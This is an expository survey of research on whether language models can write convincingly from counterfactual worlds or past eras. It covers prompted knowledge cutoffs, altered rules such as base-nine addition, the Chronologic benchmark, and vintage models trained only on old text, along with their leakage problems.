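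Anyone comparing texts from two worlds can use this check. For example, a user could request doctors' letters from this winter, some from hospitals with a shortage of antibiotics and some from hospitals without one, and ask where each doctor was born. If the answers differ, the prompt has changed more than the supply of drugs. The check is much less useful if the prompt describes a world where nobody ever discovered antibiotics, because that could change almost anything about a doctor alive today. Only facts from before the real discovery would have to stay the same.

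### Telling a model to forget what came later

Some users want to change what the writer knows rather than a fact about the scene. People who test forecasting want this because a new model's training data covers most past events, which leaves few questions that it can't answer from memory. An instruction such as "assume your knowledge ends in 2018" doesn't remove the later knowledge. Unlike methods that edit a model's stored facts, it leaves the weights unchanged, so the later knowledge can still influence the answer.

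Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three sets of questions. The first contained direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who the American president was at the cutoff. The second covered the meaning of words like "TikTok", which in 2010 would have suggested a clock. The third covered the consequences of later events. For example, the model had to give the year of the Tokyo Olympics with a cutoff in 2018. The right answer was 2020, the planned year, because the pandemic had not yet delayed the games to 2021. To give that answer, the model has to leave out the effect of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.

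DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the consequences. They could avoid stating a fact they weren't supposed to know, but most of the time they still gave answers that followed from it. Even these scores come from lenient tests. For facts and consequences, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction made it switch. For word meanings, any shift towards the older meaning counted as a success.

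Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on how the instruction was worded.

A short reminder can also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff in one sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year before answering. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut the share to 25.1%, perhaps because its reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. So longer reasoning doesn't always help, and the advantage of R1 and o3 may come more from their training than from the extra text.

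The percentages from these two studies are hard to compare. With the basic instruction and every changed answer counted as a success, GPT-4o scored 56.7% on consequences in the later study and 14.4% in the earlier one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

Another test covers 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. The model was given a cutoff date up to nine years before an event and had to say whether an event with that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 correctly answered no 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both reminders. But a person in 1780 couldn't have confidently said no if asked about the French Revolution. They would have said they had never heard of it, or wondered why somebody was asking.

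### Ignorance in forecasts

Forecasts are a stricter test, because knowing the outcome can improve a model's probability without appearing in its text. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models more than 470 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 questions concerned events that every model could have read about in training, and the rest concerned events after every model's knowledge cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, since human forecasters found the two almost equally hard.

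The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars fill so much of the training text. A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions weren't simply harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered late 2024, had an average squared error of 0.136 on questions about those months. GPT-5.1, whose training text did not cover them, had an error of 0.204 on the same questions. The two models had similar errors on events that neither could have read about.

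Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect its use of later knowledge. Li and colleagues checked the written reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff and found none in over 98% of it. Yet the gap remained, and it was larger for the reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine before 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point, but its final answer was 4%. The written reasoning doesn't show whether it had other reasons to go lower or drew on what it had read about the following year.

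Reasoning models thus did best in one study and worst in another, probably because people unaware of the pandemic would all give the same answer to the Olympics question, 2020. A model that knows about the pandemic can work out that it should ignore it and give that answer. But a forecaster who didn't know the result would have been unsure about the ceasefire, and it is much harder for a model that knows the result to work out exactly how unsure.

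The first skill may be enough to keep obvious anachronisms out of a letter supposedly written before some event. It gives less assurance that the letter will get right what the writer fears, what they bother to mention, or which of two rival politicians they take more seriously.

### Altered rules

A prompt can also change a rule. Early tests found that models followed such changes to some extent, though not always by reasoning from the new rule. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models sentences about hypothetical situations, and the models consistently set aside real-world facts. Word association alone could produce that result. In an invented example, a model might complete "If horses ate meat, farmers would feed them" with "beef" because it reasoned from the condition, or because the word "meat" made "beef" more likely. If it also writes "beef" after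 "Because horses don't eat meat, farmers feed them", it is probably relying on the association. Li, Yu and Ettinger concluded that simple word associations explained most of the effect. They found that only GPT-3 responded to the finer grammar of hypothetical sentences, and that even this response was not independent of those associations.

Arithmetic avoids some of this, because the right answer under a new rule usually isn't a word that the rule suggests. Base nine has no digit 9, and every carry is worth nine. In 45 + 38, the last digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the sum ends in 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the sum is 84, whereas in base ten it would be 83.

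Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of several bases and asked it to work step by step. It got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. It could name the next number in base nine 90% of the time, so it had mostly understood the request. It did better in base sixteen (74.0%), which programmers often use, than in base eleven (56.5%), although eleven is much closer to ten. That suggests it relied partly on sums in its training data.

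Worked examples in the prompt helped a lot. GPT-4 got 48.1% of the base-nine sums right with one example, 79.7% with four, and 88.4% with sixteen. The examples probably led GPT-4 to use a method it already had, since they couldn't have taught it to add from scratch.

Wu and colleagues altered the rules in ten other tasks too. When they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, GPT-4 could still identify where the pieces stood, but its accuracy in judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense lowered accuracy less, from 98.8% to 82.7%. On most tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones, so some of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues note that some altered tasks may simply be harder, and that the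 training text may have included some of the altered rules.

### What reasoning models changed

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested newer models on questions about short computer programs, with separate results for Pearl's second and third levels. Suppose a program doubles an input and adds a number. If the user states that the number is 5 and sets the input to 4, the answer is 13. This is an intervention with every rule stated, and two reasoning models from early 2025, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, got nearly all such questions right.

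Now suppose the user doesn't state the number, but reports that an input of 3 produced 11 and asks what an input of 4 would have produced. The model has to work out that the hidden number is 5, then change the input and run the program again. The same two models scored below 50% on these questions. Most models without reasoning training scored under 10% on the versions with loops, although they could reach over 70% on the corresponding intervention questions.

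Giving the model a procedure can make up for part of this. GPT-4o, using a guided method from *CounterBench* (2025), answered every basic counterfactual question correctly and averaged 89.8% across all question types. *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence* (2025) found that networks trained on artificial data can learn counterfactual reasoning from examples in the prompt if their training data were diverse enough. This agrees with the regression experiments.

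But reasoning training does not guarantee that a model will follow a rule that contradicts what it has learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the one with 3 billion, and their working showed that they went back to memorised facts. Both models are small, and the largest models may do much better.

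A user can guard against this by stating the new rule with a few worked consequences, then testing the model on a case where the old and new rules give different answers. For base-nine addition, 45 + 38 is a useful test, but 12 + 13 is not, because the answer is 25 in both base nine and base ten.

### What people under the rules would write

All of these tests have right answers that can be calculated from the stated rules. The base-nine sum is 84 even if nobody has ever used base nine. Writing from such a world also requires correct calculation, since a letter with wrong sums would fail, but it requires something more that the rules don't provide.

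A prompt might describe a country that has always counted in base nine, where people write "100" for our eighty-one. A model can work out that their hundredth birthdays come nineteen years earlier than ours and are therefore far more common. But the rule doesn't determine whether families there would hold a big party because a hundred is a round number, or hardly notice because so many people reach that age. A model will probably describe the big party, because people in our world write about hundredth birthdays as great occasions.

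People in a world that counts in nines wouldn't mention it, just as the doctors wouldn't mention the lack of antibiotics. But a model that has just read the rule in a prompt is likely to mention it, much as the simulated customers gave too much weight to the price of the other soft drink. Asking the model not to mention the rule removes the mention but doesn't supply what those people would have written about instead.

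Similarly, a reasoning model can probably apply the rule about more severe illnesses to each of a doctor's patients without a mistake. But it can only estimate how calmly the doctor would write after thirty years of such patients, because that depends on how people react, and the doctors in its training data worked under other conditions.

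## Asking a present-day model to write from the past

The past is a useful test because readers can compare a model's writing with real documents. Many doctors practised for thirty years before antibiotics existed, and libraries hold some of what they wrote. If a model writes a letter as a doctor in 1890, a reader can compare how calmly it describes a dying patient with how calmly real doctors did. No letters from 2060 exist yet, and none will ever exist from a version of today's world without antibiotics.

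Historians and social scientists want text written from a past perspective for research. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, give the example of the "New Woman" novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Researchers can't rerun history without those novels, but they could fine-tune one model with them and another without them, then compare what the two write about marriage. The comparison is informative only if the models write roughly as people of the period did.

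### Why the past is the easier case

A present-day model's training text includes a lot of old writing, and a model asked to write from 1890 doesn't have to separate the effects of missing antibiotics from those of missing scanners, since 1890 had neither. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can write from a world that left no documents, but failure suggests it would struggle with almost any harder request.

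A model may also have memorised the text that a tester wants to compare its writing with. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) checked for this by masking the only name in short passages from 571 works of fiction and asking models to fill it in. One of the researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right, so a model that often succeeds has probably seen the book. GPT-4 correctly filled in 24% of the names in novels from before 1923 and 98% of those in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Its accuracy on old books was closely correlated with how often their sentences appeared on the web. *OWL* (2025) also found that accuracy was higher for famous books than for less prominent ones, for which it was close to zero.

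GPT-4's wrong guesses tended to be names from books it had memorised. A model therefore learns best the parts of the past that people still quote, so a prompt about an unknown Victorian governess may produce text closer to *Jane Eyre* than to real governesses' letters.

### Continuing a book from 1913

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. They tried this with one example of period prose and with twenty. For comparison, they trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914.

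One paragraph, about early cinema, ended with a promise to discuss cold light in photography briefly. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and was useful for photographing wildlife. GPT-1914 used the right vocabulary, writing about gelatine plates and collodion-coated paper, but its reasoning about exposure times was muddled.

To measure style across many passages, the researchers trained another program to estimate when a text was published. Its estimate for any one passage may be far off, so they compared the whole distribution of estimated dates for the continuations with the distribution for real passages. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of real passages that the program puts in period $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of continuations it puts there, then

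$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no dates in common. (With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69.) Suppose the program dates 90% of real passages before 1950 and 10% after. The divergence is about 0.30 if it dates 30% of the continuations before 1950, and about 0.004 if it dates 85% before 1950.

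With one example, GPT-4o's divergence from real prose was 0.310, and its continuations were most often dated to the twenty-first century. With twenty examples, the divergence was slightly worse, at 0.350. GPT-1914's divergence was 0.006. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on about two thousand passages from 1905 to 1914 with their real continuations, which brought its divergence to 0.002.

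Extra examples have also had limited benefit in other work on style. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) prompted models with up to twenty excerpts from an author, and the imitations were best with five. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), giving GPT-4o five of a person's emails raised the share of its imitations that a detector classified as human from 0.1% to 17%, but with five Reddit posts or blog entries the share stayed below 1%. Examples show the model what the writing looks like, but after post-training it may still have a strong tendency to write in its own way.

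### Could experts pick out the real passage?

The divergence measures only whether the dates look right overall. A text can have the vocabulary of 1910 and still contain ideas from a century later, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens also asked people to judge the writing. They chose 250 passages on subjects that writers of the time understood differently from writers today. One encyclopedia entry attributed beriberi, which is caused by a vitamin deficiency, to a fungus. Another passage described a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a place without air. They wrote a question that each passage could answer and put the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on the other passages.

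At first, three experts read the models' answers one at a time and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written each one. They accepted 48% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned models. However, they found the work hard and often had to look things up. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, but experts who call most answers plausible will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.554 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody had measured how often the experts would have rejected a real passage.

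A second test avoided both problems. A new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real source, and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned models' answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If nobody could tell the four apart, each would be chosen about 25% of the time.

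By the date measure, the fine-tuned model's writing was almost indistinguishable from real prose. The readers were somewhat better at telling the two apart. In the trials where they picked either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Depending on the model, up to 20% of the prompted answers also included a remark such as "I am not familiar with" something "as of 1914", which a writer in 1914 would have had no reason to make. The experts did not count these remarks against the models when rating plausibility, so the figure of 64% for GPT-4o is probably too high.

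Prompting and fine-tuning also gave opposite results when models imitated individual authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American writing programmes and three AI models imitated 50 well-known authors. Readers with the same training as the writers judged which excerpts were more faithful to the author's style, without knowing who had written them. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, readers chose the AI's excerpt about 29% of the time (odds ratio 0.16). When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, readers chose the AI's excerpt 74% of the time (odds ratio 8.16). An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

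Readers without that training did not clearly prefer the style of either the prompted or the human excerpts, so anyone who tests imitations on casual readers may decide too early that they are good. The fine-tuned models also did better against human imitators than the fine-tuned historical model did against real prose. A living novelist imitating a famous one has to copy another writer's style, much as the model does, but a writer from 1910 was writing without having to imitate anything.

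### The questions in Chronologic

The same group later built a larger test in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. They avoided famous authors and deliberately included books by women and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

Each question comes with a short description of its source. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and its source is described as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. The historian credited Indians, who had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A British government report of 1882 gave Macaulay the decisive role. Both answers are genuine and fit the period, but the report's answer is wrong for this question.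 A prompt that asks only for a "Victorian" view doesn't specify which of the two is wanted.

Some questions require the model to fill a gap in a passage. Others test facts, including a few that nobody could have known at the time. For example, if an author of 1924 is asked about a type of radio antenna from the 1940s, the right answer is "insufficient information." In the hardest group, the model has to write a few sentences that could have appeared in a particular source, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel.

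### Separate scores for style and substance

For style, the researchers trained two programs. One estimates a text's date, and the other estimates whether it is real period prose or an AI imitation. Real passages from 1880 do not all look as if they came from exactly 1880, so Underwood and colleagues rank each answer among real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a model's answers looked just like real ones, their percentile ranks would be evenly spread. The date fidelity score measures how far they are from an even spread:

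$$f = 100\left(1 - \frac{\max(0,\, D - D_0)}{0.5 - D_0}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the average distance the ranks would have to move to become evenly spread, and $D_0$ is the same distance for random samples of real prose, whose ranks are never perfectly even. If every answer looked more modern than every real passage, $D$ would be 0.5 and the score would be 0. With a $D$ of 0.06 and a $D_0$ of 0.01, the score would be about 90. A similar calculation converts the second program's estimates into a score for human authenticity.

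Substance is harder to score. For 520 of the questions, a Claude model compares the answer with the real one, without knowing which is which, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346, including all the period writing, have no clear line between right and wrong. Claude therefore compares each answer with several others, including real passages and imitations of varying quality. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the wins and losses into a strength $\theta$ for each text:

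$$p(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

In one question, a US Army engineer in 1861 explains whether rifled guns will replace the new smooth-bore ones. The two real passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and a good imitation by Claude Opus 5 had 1.34. GPT-4o's answer had −1.65, so the formula gives it about a 5% chance of beating that imitation. It suggested that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which is too confident about the outcome. The answer earned 0.159 of a point. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that real passages score 0.9 on average, so a score near 90 on these questions would be about as good as real text.

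Six human readers served as a check on the comparisons. Any two readers agreed with each other 67% of the time, and readers agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time. On period writing, readers prefer the better-scoring of two models about 55% of the time when the gap is 10 points, and gaps of less than 11 points may be due to chance.

### What the scores show

The scores run from 0 to 100, and every model here answered freely in its own words.

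| Model | Filling gaps | Period writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

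Both studies tested GPT-4o, and it did badly on dates each time. In Chronologic, its answers looked 79 years too modern on average. With prompting alone, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was off by only 4 years. Its date fidelity of 99.3 means that its answers were spread around the target dates almost exactly as real passages are. The 2025 study's conclusion that prompting can't produce period style was right about GPT-4o but no longer holds for the best models.

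Period writing has improved too, but it still falls well short of real passages, which average 90. Astra scores 71.4, no better than the 71.7 of GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model. As in 2025, a careful comparison can still distinguish imitations from real passages.

The two results are compatible because a text can fit its period without fitting its supposed author. For example, a passage in which an Indian nationalist of 1922 praises Macaulay may contain no anachronistic words. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* reports a similar gap. Models told to forget later events suppressed the events themselves far more often than their consequences.

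But style and substance overlap. A medical textbook of 1888 explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote that "the primary driver of blood flow" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. "Primary driver" was rare before 1960, so the phrase is a mistake of style. It also allows for other drivers, which "the real cause" does not, so the two sentences express different ideas of explanation.

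### How much the authenticity score is worth

Underwood and colleagues advise against giving much weight to human authenticity, which looks like Astra's worst result at 23.7, because fine-tuning raises it easily. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 340 questions and answers from 160 period books, its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 and its date fidelity became nearly perfect. But its score for filling gaps dropped from 65.6 to 38.9, and its gain in period writing was just under 10 points, too small to rule out chance. Someone who looked only at authenticity and date fidelity, the two style scores, would have picked this model over Astra, which did far better on every measure of substance.

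A low authenticity score doesn't necessarily mean that a text sounds modern. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, was trained only on text up to about 1930, yet its chat version scored 32.1 and its base version 32.6. The detector was trained on imitations by many models, including talkie, and may have learned to spot habits that language models share regardless of their training data. Post-training seems to add to these habits in present-day models. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that commercial detectors rated continuations by base models as far more human than those by the post-trained versions. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) concluded that six models each kept a recognisable style of their own when imitating people's reviews.

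### Why old-text models win one test and lose the other

Chronologic also has a test that checks which answer a model finds most probable, the real one or one of several wrong or anachronistic ones, without having the model write anything. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers ran the test only on models whose weights are public.

The base version of talkie did best here, giving the real answer the highest probability in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions and 24.9% of the period-writing questions. Qwen 2.5, a present-day model with 72 billion weights, scored 10.8% and 8.8%. This is worse than guessing, because a model trained mostly on modern text often assigns a higher probability to the modern-sounding wrong answer than to the real one. Fine-tuning a small version of Qwen on period books raised its gap-filling result from 8.6% to 36.2%.

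When the models had to write their own answers, talkie fell far behind. Its base version scored 1.5 on gap-filling and its chat version 6.3, apparently because the instructions were too complicated for both. Astra has no score on the probability test, so nobody knows whether it would beat talkie there.

The tests measure different abilities. Suppose 70% of doctors in 1890 would have recommended brandy for a certain kind of pneumonia and 30% would have recommended cold baths. A chatbot that recommends brandy in every letter passes the writing test, because each letter is plausible. But someone who read a hundred of its letters might conclude that no doctor recommended cold baths. A model with accurate probabilities would recommend them in about thirty.

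A novelist or a teacher may need only one good letter, but someone studying medical opinion needs the model's output to reflect how common each view was. Underwood and colleagues suggest showing a model a rule from a 1910 book of manners and measuring how the rule's probability changes with the date, country and kind of text. None of the models they tested did well enough on the probability test to support research that depends on how common different views were.

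### Swapping the descriptions

A model might score well without using the description of the source, since the question itself often suggests a period and a point of view. To test whether GPT-5.4 used the descriptions, Underwood and colleagues gave it the same questions, each paired with the description of a different source. Its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 for period writing, from 89.9 to 83.7 for gap-filling, and from 93.1 to 85.9 for knowledge.

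The descriptions guide the model, and they matter most where the answer depends on who is writing. But GPT-5.4 wrote better from the wrong descriptions than GPT-4o did from the right ones, so much of what looks like skill at taking a particular person's viewpoint may be general skill at writing old-fashioned prose on the topic asked about.

### An exaggerated past

Underwood and colleagues report that when recent models still make errors, they tend to overdo whatever sets the period apart from the present. In the models' nineteenth-century fiction, female characters are exaggeratedly pious, and characters say "thee" and "thou" where those in real novels of the period would have said "you". Critics have long called such fake archaic English "Wardour Street", after a London street once known for its imitation antiques.

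*CoMPosT* (2023), which studies how language models simulate groups of people, defines a caricature as a depiction that makes a subject easier to identify by exaggerating its defining features. By this definition, a caricature has to be partly true. Many Victorian women were pious, for example, and a story in which every woman quotes scripture is easier to recognise as Victorian than most real Victorian stories. The exaggeration would hardly affect a date score, because the vocabulary of piety is correct for the period.

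Naming the period in a prompt may lead a model to write like an outsider, because the texts that state their setting are mostly by outsiders, as with novels about a world without antibiotics. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) writes that a present-day model told to act like Abraham Lincoln adds some old words but remains a chatbot of 2026 that tries to be helpful.

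What real writers took for granted is harder to imitate. In an informal test, Underwood and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to pick out the imitations among four sentences about sleeves, two of them from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly identified one as the work of a language model. That sentence described the shape of a sleeve without naming a fabric or a type of sleeve, and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". A real sentence listed piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace without further comment, for readers who already knew what a sleeve looked like and wanted to know what to buy.

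Claude's explanation was right about all four sentences, though it may not describe how Claude reached its answer. Reasoning models can also recognise their own failures. When the researchers showed them their low-scoring answers next to the real ones, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2025, the earlier study tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require a model trained on period text from the start. These results led Underwood and colleagues to think instead that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that know the present and reflect on how the past differed.

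A user could try this by having a model write several letters and then criticise them. But in the experiment, the model always had a real passage for comparison. It may be much worse at finding the flaws in its own letter if it has only other imitations to compare it with.

### Testing a prompt for letters from 1890

Someone testing a prompt for doctors' letters from 1890 can reuse most of these methods on a small scale. They would start by collecting real letters by little-known doctors and choosing subjects that doctors understood differently at the time, such as beriberi. A letter about the weather would be easier to imitate but would be a weaker test.

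The next step is to check whether the model has memorised the letters. Underwood and colleagues masked 60 names in 16 of their books and asked four models to fill them in, and the models got none right in 240 attempts. The models could pick the names in some books from a list, but they did no better on Chronologic's questions about those books than on its questions about the others. This is good evidence against memorisation in those four models, but GPT-6 Astra was not one of them, so the check is worth repeating with whatever model is in use. The check can only show whether the model remembers these letters, and the model will still have learned about the period from other texts.

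The tester then pairs each real letter with a generated one of similar length on the same case, removes the labels, and asks a reader who knows the period to pick the real one in each pair. A reader guessing at random will get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. But if the reader gets 11 right, the letters may still differ in ways that 20 pairs are too few to reveal. Asking the reader to explain each choice helps separate complaints about wording from complaints about what the doctor believes or does.

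The tester should also run the prompt again with the doctor changed to an army surgeon or a doctor in Madras in the same year. If readers can't match the letters to the doctors, the model is probably writing as a generic Victorian. Generating a few dozen letters from one prompt may reveal caricature that no single letter shows. One doctor who prays at the bedside is believable, but if the doctor prays in every letter, the tester can compare that with how many real doctors of the period did.

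Even a perfect result would cover only the kind of people whose letters survive. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* distinguishes between claims about texts, about the public discussion they belonged to, and about the population. It argues that models of old text capture surviving archives rather than the minds of past societies. A model that matches the published letters of 1890 may provide very little evidence of what the doctors told their patients, and less of what the patients thought.

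## Asking a model of old text for later events and ideas

A present-day model that writes as a doctor of 1890 has to leave out much of what it has read. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a vintage model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date, and asking it about later events and ideas. For a model whose training text ends in 1930, the year 1950 is in the future, as 2060 is for us, but we can check the model's answers against what happened.

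The questions people ask such models differ in what their answers depend on. Someone might ask a model trained on text up to 1930 who will win the American election of 1948, how families would react to a drug that cures pneumonia, how to make that drug, or whether a certain theorem is true. The election result depends on eighteen years of chance events. The families' reaction depends on people much like those in the old text. Making the drug depends on chemistry that was already true in 1930, though nobody had done the work yet. Whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on history.

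### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie, which they believed was the largest vintage model so far. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The text ends with 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to that year.

The researchers also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design, on modern web pages. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap on tests of knowledge. Bad transcription probably explains some of the rest. When the researchers trained models on old texts transcribed by conventional software, the models reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning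 of the text raised this to 70%. So if talkie fails to predict a later event or idea, it may be because talkie is a weak model, and a better one might have found the answer in the same books.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September Underwood and colleagues were still testing the original version, which has 13 billion weights, and it scored low for period writing.

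### Text from after the cutoff

A vintage model's answers about later events are evidence of foresight only if its training data doesn't describe those events. Leakage, which is text from after the cutoff that enters the training data by mistake, is hard to prevent. Libraries record wrong dates, and publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors than older programs, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page.

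Talkie's developers built a program to find and remove anachronistic documents from its training data, but the program missed some. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933. It also listed three of his laws and dated two of them to 1935, although Congress had passed both in 1933. Leaked knowledge can evidently be patchy, so a few wrong answers about later events don't prove that a model's training data contains no later text.

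Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care with their training text in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. TypewriterLM still gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

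The researchers traced both answers to likely sources. One was an annual report on American mineral resources that began in 1882, and the other was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue gave each series the date of its first volume, so the filter let through volumes from many decades later.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage more systematically by asking several vintage models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. To pass the strict test, an answer needed the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient test required only the detail.

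| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat training set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, cutoff 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of events after its cutoff, but it showed almost none of earlier events either, so its training data might still have included later events that it could not reproduce. Talkie's result is more informative, although it also shows how much such a test can miss. Talkie gave no strictly correct answer about any of the 1,025 later events, yet it mentioned Roosevelt when asked directly about 1936.

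Modern material can also leak in when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and started with examples from etiquette books, cookbooks and letter-writing manuals. But they then had one Claude model grade talkie's replies and another hold conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues limited each answer in their chat training data to words from the old passage it was based on, plus common function words such as "the".

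That removes modern vocabulary, but they point out that a model might still have absorbed social values from after 1913, which would be hard to detect. A leaked name such as Roosevelt is easy to recognise, but if the model writes a letter dated 1910 in which a doctor respects a patient's wishes more than doctors then usually did, a reader can't tell whether the model learned this from an unusual doctor or from a book printed in 1970.

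### What surprise at later events measures

Instead of asking a model for predictions, researchers can measure how improbable it finds a description of what happened. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. If a model gives a description the probability $p$ and the description is $L$ bytes long (a byte is about one letter), then

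$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p}{L}$$

In the similar test by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base version averaged 1.14 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.61 on descriptions of events after it. Over 100 letters, the difference adds up to 47 bits, which makes the description of a later event about 100 trillion times less probable than that of an earlier one.

Levine and colleagues found that talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. An event from 1962 may be improbable to talkie because nobody foresaw it, because its description contains a name or a machine that didn't exist in 1930, or because the sentence sounds modern. The method doesn't separate these causes, so its results don't show how far ahead the model can predict.

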